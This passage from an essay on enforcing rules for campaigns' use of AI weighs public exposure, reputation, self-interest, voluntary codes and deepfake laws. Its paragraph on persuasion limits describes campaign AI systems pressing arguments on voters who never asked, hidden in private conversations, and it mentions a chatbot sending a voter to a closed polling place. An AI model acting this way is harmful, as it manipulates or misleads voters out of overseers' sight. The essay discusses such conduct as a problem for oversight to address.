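An opponent who exposes a breach can hurt the campaign before election day. This works best for ads, because the target sees them and has good reason to complain. Reporters can also expose breaches. Axios reported that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, had used AI to make the crowd look bigger in one of her Texas ads. Exposure hardly works for text conversations, phone calls or a voter file pasted into a chatbot, because opponents rarely see them. Even with ads, it comes too late if the fake appears on the last evening of the campaign.

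Consultants' concern for their reputations can protect voters when other professionals see the work and future clients would disapprove of it. This applies to ads and, to some extent, to a texting system that fails publicly. It does little to restrain a volunteer or relative of the candidate who makes videos at home and will never work on another race. Reputation can also reward a breach, because a firm known for a vicious, widely watched fake may get more calls from candidates.

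The table is wrong for many of the other rules, because a campaign that breaks them mostly hurts itself. If its chatbot sends a supporter to a closed polling place, the campaign may lose her vote whatever the opponent does. The same goes for an invented promise or a leaked voter file. A campaign manager may be tempted to break these rules to save time, but has a selfish reason to follow them. That reason is weaker because the campaign rarely learns about the votes it lost this way, but it applies even if the opponent doesn't adopt the same rules.

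Limits on persuasion have the least enforcement behind them. An AI system that argues with voters who never asked for it may win a few votes, and the breach stays hidden in private conversations. The campaign could let someone with no stake in the race read a random sample of these conversations, with names removed, and publish the findings, though few campaigns would agree to this voluntarily.

### Voluntary rules, the law or both

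Voluntary rules don't require waiting for Congress. A campaign can write one in an afternoon and change it when its tools change. Private rules can also go further than a statute. Courts overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because they failed to exempt satire, according to Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. The AAPC bans realistic deepfakes even when they are labeled. A law that did the same would face a serious First Amendment challenge, but an association can make the ban a condition of membership. Joining is voluntary, though, and members can leave.

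Public Citizen thinks deepfakes need a law. After the Republican Senate committee's ad in March, the group's co-president argued that there is "no realistic way for voters to understand" that they are watching a fake, as Prager (2026) reported in *'This Should Be Illegal'*. A law applies to both campaigns, whether or not they belong to an association, and to outside groups if legislators include them. A candidate who avoids deepfakes therefore doesn't have to trust her opponent to do the same.

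Existing federal law doesn't hold campaigns to their own AI rules. During the FEC's debate over new rules, Public Citizen pointed to AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared. The Republican National Committee replied that the law against fraudulent misrepresentation prohibits impersonation, not deception in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). That argument is legally strong, but it also supports passing a new law. Any such law would still need someone able to enforce it, and the state laws passed so far mostly don't cover accidental errors.

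Sridhar and OpenAI both want voluntary rules alongside the law. OpenAI, for example, bans large-scale campaign messaging on its products and supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Combining the two fits campaigns' incentives best. Realistic fakes of opponents need a narrow law, because a campaign that keeps its promise not to use them can lose to one that breaks it. Campaigns can set their own rules for accuracy tests, hand-offs, logs and corrections, because they benefit from these even if their opponents have none.

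The danger of this combination is that legislators may treat a weak code as a reason to delay legislation. A code deserves credit only for what it adds to the law. The AAPC's ban on labelled deepfakes adds something, at least on paper, but an icon that tells voters who paid for a fake, and not that it is fake, adds very little.
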